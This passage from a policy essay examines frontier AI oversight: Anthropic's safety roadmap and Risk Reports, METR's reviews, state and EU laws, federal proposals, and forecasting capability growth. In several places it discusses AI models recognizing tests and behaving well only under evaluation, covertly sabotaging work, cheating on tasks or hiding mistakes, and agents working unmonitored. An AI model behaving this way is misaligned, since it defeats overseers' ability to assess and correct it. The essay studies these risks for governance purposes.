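The best result was in the search for ways around the filters. Anthropic compared its automated system with outside participants in a program that pays people to find such weaknesses. It used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filter, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other, taking one or two days while people had taken weeks or months. This was an ambitious goal, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. The company assessed its own result, but it had fixed the comparison in advance, so it could not easily have declared success after a poor result.

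The last goal in the table went less well. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and used interpretability (methods for examining a model's inner workings) in its assessments, but it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. Stopping may have been sensible, though it is hard to tell from outside whether the check was useless or found nothing because all was well. Stopping also ended the company's public promise to keep checking.

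Anthropic also postponed the deadline for the study of extreme security by four and a half months to put more people on its general security improvements. It announced and explained the change ten days before the original deadline, then met the new one in substance. A regulator overseeing a program might well have agreed to the delay, but it would have asked whether any training run depended on the original date.

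Several of the remaining goals matter for more powerful models. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for sabotage and theft. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of its main set of security improvements. As of October 19, Anthropic thought AI might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then.

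### When the threshold came before the safeguards

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

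Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily count, because twice the effort may bring less than twice the progress. A steady pace would not count either, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

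*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a filing for investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card for its new model Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

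Anthropic could recognize the danger before any one model passed the test because it considered the whole series, as the invented regulator did when it refused the third run. However, this did not trigger a stop. The declaration came more than seven weeks before the target date for central records and almost eight months before the target date for the security improvements. A 2023-style rule would have required named safeguards before the relevant work continued, but the current policy lets Anthropic keep working while it finishes them. The safeguards may still arrive in time, since the company was describing models it expected, but the roadmap doesn't guarantee that they will come before the models.

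The declaration also reveals a gap in the rules on outside review. Anthropic must arrange a review when its Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether this duty applies if the company has crossed the threshold through its rate of progress but no individual model has. Anthropic should settle this before its next report, and the simplest way would be to let its own declaration trigger the duty.

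Anthropic's pause on November 30 was a release-level decision, since Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic has said explicitly since version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom is valuable, but its use depends on who runs the company, whereas a stop condition would also apply to a less cautious successor.

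### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its second Risk Report, a 186-page document published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also discussed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. The periodic report covered this model, but a review held only before release would have missed it, as it would have missed the OpenAI research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

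These reports feed into decisions on individual models. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as low and referred readers to the August report for the reason. Any error in that report would therefore also affect the risk rating for these two models.

The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out such an error in the other direction. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological and chemical weapons had a gap that it did not notice for 11 months, and it now considers that danger greater than it did before. The February Risk Report had therefore probably relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. A promise to maintain a safeguard is of little use if nobody checks that it works. Thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other lapses, including a case in which unmonitored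 AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's argument about misalignment in several steps. The company first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to sabotage work unnoticed. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Finally, it argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment remained.

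Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for its claim about hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained bad models, the training methods it used, and its tests of the models themselves. It judges that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". As with the vetoes of OpenAI's senior leaders, combining them this way works only if they are largely independent. If they share a flaw, the four together may be little stronger than one alone.

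A model and its predecessors may well share a flaw. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them would distort the results of its own assessment, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

### What METR found

METR, the evaluation organization that surveyed companies' safety policies, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

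Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples the company had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

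METR's reason for agreeing matters more for approving a program than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, an approver can't assume the next model will be safe too. Good monitoring or reliable alignment would give some reason to trust later models, though each would still need checking. On METR's account, the August report supported continuing to use the models of July 2026 but gave little support for approving their successors.

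METR had been more critical of the February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Outside reviewers can therefore improve a company's reasoning even without the power to refuse approval, if the company is willing to listen.

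METR reviewed the same section of the August report with much deeper access, including to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, five days before Anthropic's announcement to investors.

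By then the models under review were almost four months old, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. Careful reviews take time, and at this pace they will often describe models the company has already replaced. One solution is to have reviewers inside the company before the report is written. In September, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them by November, and he wants the law to require access like an employee's. Such evaluators could see a safeguard fail in the week it happened, but they would still need a way to stop the work.

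### How other companies' frameworks compare

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework stays closer to the original 2023 idea. The company defines "critical capability levels" and tests its models for signs that they are approaching one. When a model reaches such a level, staff must make a safety case before releasing it. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, staff must also make a safety case before large-scale internal use.

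| Company | What it reviews | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All covered models together, and some individually | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much riskier models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Each frontier reinforcement learning run and each model | Before the run, before wide staff use and before release | Senior leaders, with the board's safety committee able to delay a release |
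| Google DeepMind | Each model that reaches a critical level | Before release, and before large-scale internal use for some models | A company governance body |

Google DeepMind's rule is easier to enforce on a single model, because the safety case must come before the release. Anthropic's periodic report gives a better view of the whole company, including models it never releases. The two would work well together, with the report setting the conditions and a check on each model confirming that the model meets them.

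Conditions for halting development are common in the policies METR surveyed, but Anthropic's policy now has fewer firm ones than its first version did. Its most distinctive features, the roadmap and the regular reports on all covered models, would be among the easier for a regulator to adopt because both already have dates and a published record.

An outside organization can also assess several companies over the same period. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The study covered February 16 to March 16, regardless of what each company released in that time.

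## What laws require: company-wide plans and reports on each model

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since required large developers to write a company-wide plan and report on each new model. None of these laws requires a regulator to approve the plan or the report.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
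|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Company-wide plan | Framework sent to the EU's AI Office | Published framework | Published framework |
| Report on each model | Sent to the AI Office around the time of release | Published by the day of release | Published by the day of release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
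| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Approval before release | None | None | None, but the developer must register |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

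The Act leaves the details to the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which a developer can follow to show that it complies. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A company that signs the code must have a safety framework before it releases a model, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. In the framework, the company defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and says when it will run lighter tests during development. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. Of everything the three laws require, this estimate comes closest to covering a development program, but the company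 doesn't need permission to train the model.

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the company must go through the full risk process before each major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report, which the law firm BCLP says is due before the model goes on the market. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the Code allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim report at once.

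In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the stop conditions of a program-level approval, except that nothing stops automatically when one occurs. The company must update the report if it has reason to think its explanation has been seriously weakened, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. The Code has a separate rule for models similar to ones the company has already assessed.

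The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and under the Code it may not go ahead if they aren't. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. These powers give the EU something close to a veto, though officials will often use it only after people have started using the model. They may have no power over a model that a company doesn't release, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. It probably wouldn't have covered the OpenAI research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

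### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) focuses more on internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of its own use of models. It must also describe how it reviews those risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. The legislature did not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

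Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so promising more exposes it to more legal risk. It can also change the framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law would still have allowed Anthropic to loosen its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 and explain the change three weeks after the release.

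The developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Because the report can come out on the same day as the model, nobody outside the company is guaranteed time to read it and object before the release.

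The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The summaries can cover models that the public doesn't know about. They are confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. The law doesn't give these officials the power to stop the work.

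The state attorney general can sue a company that violates SB 53. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the largest fine for one violation would be $1 million, while the EU's could reach $600 million. SB 53's whistleblower protections may do more than its fines to make companies comply. A company may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks for telling the attorney general, with good reason, that its work is dangerous or that it is breaking the law. These employees are the most likely to know if the company is ignoring its framework.

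### New York

New York nearly adopted a standard for the models themselves. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then, she and the legislature had agreed on changes. She signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It follows California's law closely and no longer contains the ban.

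The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in a few ways. A new office in New York's financial regulator must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months, whereas in California the developer only has to announce its schedule. The office can also pass the summaries to other government bodies and write further rules.

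New York's act requires large developers to register with the office, but not to get its approval. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The statement mainly lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the act does not provide for the office to reject a complete statement because the developer's plans are dangerous. The office can decide what else the statement must contain, so it could perhaps ask for a list of planned training runs, but it would probably need a new law to refuse any of them.

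### Proposals for a federal law

The United States has no federal law that requires testing or approval before release. The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, a coalition asked the administration in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the review's framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

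The White House has also sought company-wide promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors with good access could find problems that a company has missed or hidden, but they would not be approving anything unless they had the power to refuse.

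Congress has moved slowly, and although eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

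*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals, none of which Congress had passed by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A model would need approval before release |
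| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | Officials could block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would require a regulator's approval for each model release. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to overseeing a program, because officials could require a developer to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or on the resources it uses to develop them. They could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The regulator in the invented four-run program set similar limits, on compute and test scores, and staying within them earned the developer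 permission for its next run. Under the SAFE AI Act, each model would still have to pass its own tests.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The invented program also lasted 18 months, long enough for a developer to train several generations of models.

### The case for regulating developers

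California and New York use both the compute used for a model and the company's revenue to decide whom their laws cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the company, and their argument has four premises.

They first argue that compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous and is getting harder to measure. It is unclear whether to count the compute used to generate training text with another model, or the compute lost when a training run fails and restarts. A large model might also discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model that falls below the threshold. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but does not mention machine-written training data. States could also answer these questions differently.

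The next premise is that lawmakers have no better property for deciding which models a law covers. A law could cover only models with dangerous abilities, but experts disagree about how to measure those abilities, which may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, since finding one would make them subject to the law. This premise is probably the strongest of the four. It also counts against company policies that require safeguards only after tests show that a model has crossed a threshold.

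Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from a company's activities as a whole. A misaligned model that helps train or monitor other models can spread its faults to them. And when developers constantly adjust and combine models, it is hard to say when a changed model counts as a new one. SB 53 leaves this largely to the developer, which must explain in its framework how it decides that a changed model needs another report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures about all the company's models, with extra ones for any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a similar pattern.

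Companies are easier to keep track of than models. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and their spending changes more slowly than their technology. A legislator with no training in AI can understand a threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending, and such a threshold would exempt small startups.

Together, these premises make a good case for basing a law's coverage on the company. They don't show what a covered company should have to do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open. The duties could range from publishing information to the constant inspections and operating licenses used in nuclear power. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a place for rules about particular models within a law that covers companies.

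The choice of company threshold still matters. Suppose a startup spends $2 billion on research in a year before it sells anything. It would meet the spending threshold, but its revenue would be too low for California to treat it as a large developer, so it could use a powerful model internally without writing a framework or sending the state any summaries.

### Objections to relying on the company

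A well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Good security and honest managers make staff more likely to notice the danger and respond, but they don't determine what a model can do. For example, investigators found no manufacturing or dosing mistake behind the Northwick Park injuries. A regulator that examined only the company would have to trust its staff to test each model well, so it makes sense to keep some tests of the models themselves.

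Thresholds based on size also miss small developers. If the cost of training a model with given abilities fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and admit they have no very good answer. They would strengthen critical infrastructure against attack, and argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because their models would pose new or greater risks. In SB 53, California's legislators also acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day require another law.

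A company might also split itself up to stay below a threshold, but this seems easier to prevent. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and California counts affiliates' revenue together. There are also so few frontier developers that this kind of evasion would be hard to hide.

Approving a company is also different from approving its program. If the regulator in the four-run example had licensed the developer because its security and management were good, the developer could have made its third run ten times larger without asking. Under the program approval, it needed a new decision even to make that run as large as planned, because the second model's score had risen too fast. A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a company's license, since that would stop even its safe work. Suspending one run is a smaller step, and so a more credible threat. A regulator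 could combine the two approaches by requiring a check on the company before approving any program.

### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The FDA tested a form of company approval in its software pre-certification pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Developers update medical software often, so the agency hoped to avoid a full review of every product and every change. It would appraise the company first, and a company with a strong record could then get a shorter review for some products and skip review for some low-risk ones. The company would collect data on how these products performed in use.

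More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency developed an appraisal based on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. In 2019 it began testing whether it could learn as much from an appraisal and a shorter review as from an ordinary application, partly by re-examining products it had already reviewed.

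The appraisals never replaced ordinary review, because the law required the FDA to judge each device. In 2018, three senators had questioned whether the agency had the authority to do otherwise. The FDA could try the approach only within its existing process for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, and few suitable products came up. In September 2022, it concluded that the new system would require a change in the law.

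The pilot had too few cases to establish whether a good appraisal predicts safe products, which an AI regulator would most need to know before certifying companies. That December, Congress changed the law on medical software. It authorized the change control plans, each of which covers a single device, but did not let the FDA certify companies.

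## How far the evidence on one model covers the next

Regulators or company leaders who approve a program have to judge models that nobody has trained yet. Developers can predict some properties of these models quite precisely and others hardly at all. The properties that matter most for safety are among the hardest to predict.

### From training loss to behavior

Developers are best at predicting a model's training loss. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity, the related measure that OpenAI has proposed as a common yardstick for AI companies, would be 8. As a developer adds compute (*C*) and data in the right proportions,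 the loss falls along a curve of the form

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *L*∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The developer works out *A* and α from small training runs and then calculates the loss of a large one. If α is 0.05, for example, each doubling of compute removes about 3.4 percent of the removable loss.

An approver needs to know what a model will be able to do, not just how low its loss will be. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* accepts that loss tracks many useful abilities reasonably well, but notes that models sometimes gain abilities nobody predicted. Some of these surprises occur because a task requires many steps to go right in a row. If breaking into a server takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed in 12 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent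 per step it will succeed in 36 percent, and at 98 percent in 67 percent. Slow improvement on single steps would therefore look like a sudden jump to someone who counted only successful break-ins.

The essay mainly argues that regulators could rely on compute as a guide to a model's abilities only while companies improved their models mostly through pretraining. Once companies turned to reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and training text written by other models, the same compute could produce quite different abilities. The essay also suggests that predictability might return if AI systems did enough of the research. A company could then turn compute into new ideas at a fairly steady rate, and progress would look smooth even though each idea was a surprise.

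Something like this may be happening, since several measures of AI progress in 2026 follow fairly smooth trends. But these trends track the best available model over time, whereas the old scaling laws related a single training run's performance to its inputs. A regulator can use the trends to estimate what next summer's best model will do, but they are much less useful for predicting what one company's third run will produce.

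Forecasting a dangerous ability is even harder, because the forecaster must predict a test score and then judge what an attacker could do with a model that achieves it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, warns developers that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm. It has them estimate when they will exceed each level of risk, giving early, middle and late dates with probabilities. A regulator could later check how often the true date fell inside the range, and use that record to decide how much to trust the next forecast.

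Developers have no established way to forecast a model's behavior, such as whether it will cheat on a task or hide a mistake. Two models with the same loss and similar scores can behave differently, because behavior depends on which actions the developer rewarded and which examples the model saw. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it expects to keep meeting its own standard for misalignment but won't guarantee it, partly because later models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

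### How earlier forecasts have fared

Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Some 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If a regulator had written this test into a three-year approval, it would have stopped being useful in the second year, because a model that solves nearly everything and a much stronger one get almost the same score. The same could happen in the invented four-run program. If its third model solved 98 percent of the hacking tasks, the regulator would know that the model had exceeded the 45 percent limit, but not how much more capable it was than the limit allowed.

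Averages over many tests are steadier than individual test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a large number of benchmarks into one scale, and an Epoch data insight from September 2026 estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was above the trend and five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Five points is a little over four months of progress at the average rate. An error of that size matters here, though it would be respectable in most fields, because a developer can train and start using a new model in four months.

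A high score on Epoch's index is also an uncertain guide to practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

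Suppose a developer had used that trend to schedule its safeguards. At one of its risk levels, METR's template requires stronger security before a company develops a model that can finish half of the machine learning projects that take an expert eight hours. Going from 50 minutes to eight hours takes about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, so the developer would have planned for February 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. The estimate was rough, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's software tasks aren't quite the projects that the template describes. Even so, the safeguards would probably have been about a year late.

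In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a plausible range of 15 to 40. In early March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she decided that this was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's latest figure, from late November, is up to 27 hours. METR measured it on a new and harder set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but her first forecast looks better than her revised one. A regulator that rewrote a program's limits after each striking result could easily make them worse.

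### Eighteen months at the present pace

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon after *t* months would be 27 × 2^(*t*/3.6) hours. The table compares this with a doubling time 10 percent longer or shorter, and with the old seven-month trend.

| Months from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling time 10% longer or shorter | Doubling every 7 months |
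|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 hours | 46 to 51 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 77 to 97 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 221 to 352 hours | 89 hours |
| 18 | 864 hours | 630 to 1,270 hours | 160 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 864 hours is about five months of work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without assuming that the human completion times were exact, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent uncertainty in the doubling time matters little over three months, but over 18 months it makes the top of the projected range twice the bottom. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours.

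A more serious problem is that the doubling time keeps changing. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The 3.6-month figure is shorter still, at about 110 days. Over an 18-month program, a regulator that assumed a seven-month doubling time would expect horizons to grow sixfold, but with a 3.6-month doubling time they would grow 32-fold.

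One likely cause is AI's own contribution to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. An 18-month program could therefore contain 23 to 54 months of progress at the earlier pace. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator would have to insist on seeing such evidence before approving a program that depended on it.

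### What a longer horizon says about danger

A model with a horizon of 864 hours would not necessarily be 32 times as dangerous as one with a horizon of 27 hours. Even task difficulty doesn't rise steadily with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

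Very long horizons may also matter less than they seem to. Cotra points out that people usually split months-long projects into smaller pieces, so an AI system that can reliably do two weeks of work (about 80 hours) might be able to make progress on projects of any length by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubts this will fully work. If it mostly does, though, reaching about 80 hours matters much more than going from there to 864 hours, and the present trend would reach 80 hours in under six months.

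METR's horizon also mostly reflects software tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and use the results in reinforcement learning. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

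*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models on its real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting Epoch's index into time horizons adds uncertainty to the comparison, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a description of what a model can do in an office.

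A model's unreliability is a weaker reason to relax about misuse. A company needs an AI worker that succeeds nearly every time, while an attacker can keep trying. If a model breaks into a given system in only 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 64 percent chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model trying to sabotage its own developer unnoticed would need to be more reliable, since a single clumsy attempt could expose it. The same time horizon can therefore be alarming for one danger and fairly reassuring for another, so a program's limits have to be based on tests for each danger.

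### How long an approval should last

The trend still helps an approver decide when evidence is too old to rely on. If the approver will let horizons grow by a factor of *g* before testing again, and horizons double every *D* months, the evidence lasts *D* × log₂(*g*) months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an approver who accepts a doubling can wait 3.6 months before testing again, and one who accepts a fourfold increase can wait 7.2. At that rate, an 18-month permission means accepting a 32-fold increase.

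Any time limit on the evidence should run from the date testers examine the model, because the review takes time. The models in METR's November review of Anthropic's automated research were almost four months old when the review was published, long enough for the length of tasks models can complete to double on the present trend.

Developers fairly object that short approvals would make it hard to raise money for chips and data centers, which they have to order and build years ahead. A regulator can meet much of this objection by reviewing an 18-month plan once, including its methods, safeguards and conditions, and then granting permission for only one run or about four months at a time. It would renew the permission when the latest model's results support the next step. The developer would know the rules for the whole period, though no one would know in advance whether each renewal would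 be granted.

### When a new model needs a new review

A short approval must still specify which models it covers. Anthropic's earlier policies set numerical thresholds for this. Under the first version, staff had to repeat their comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of post-training improvements. Effective compute measures both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the methods, so doubling both quadruples it. In 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six because teams had been putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality to meet the shorter deadline.

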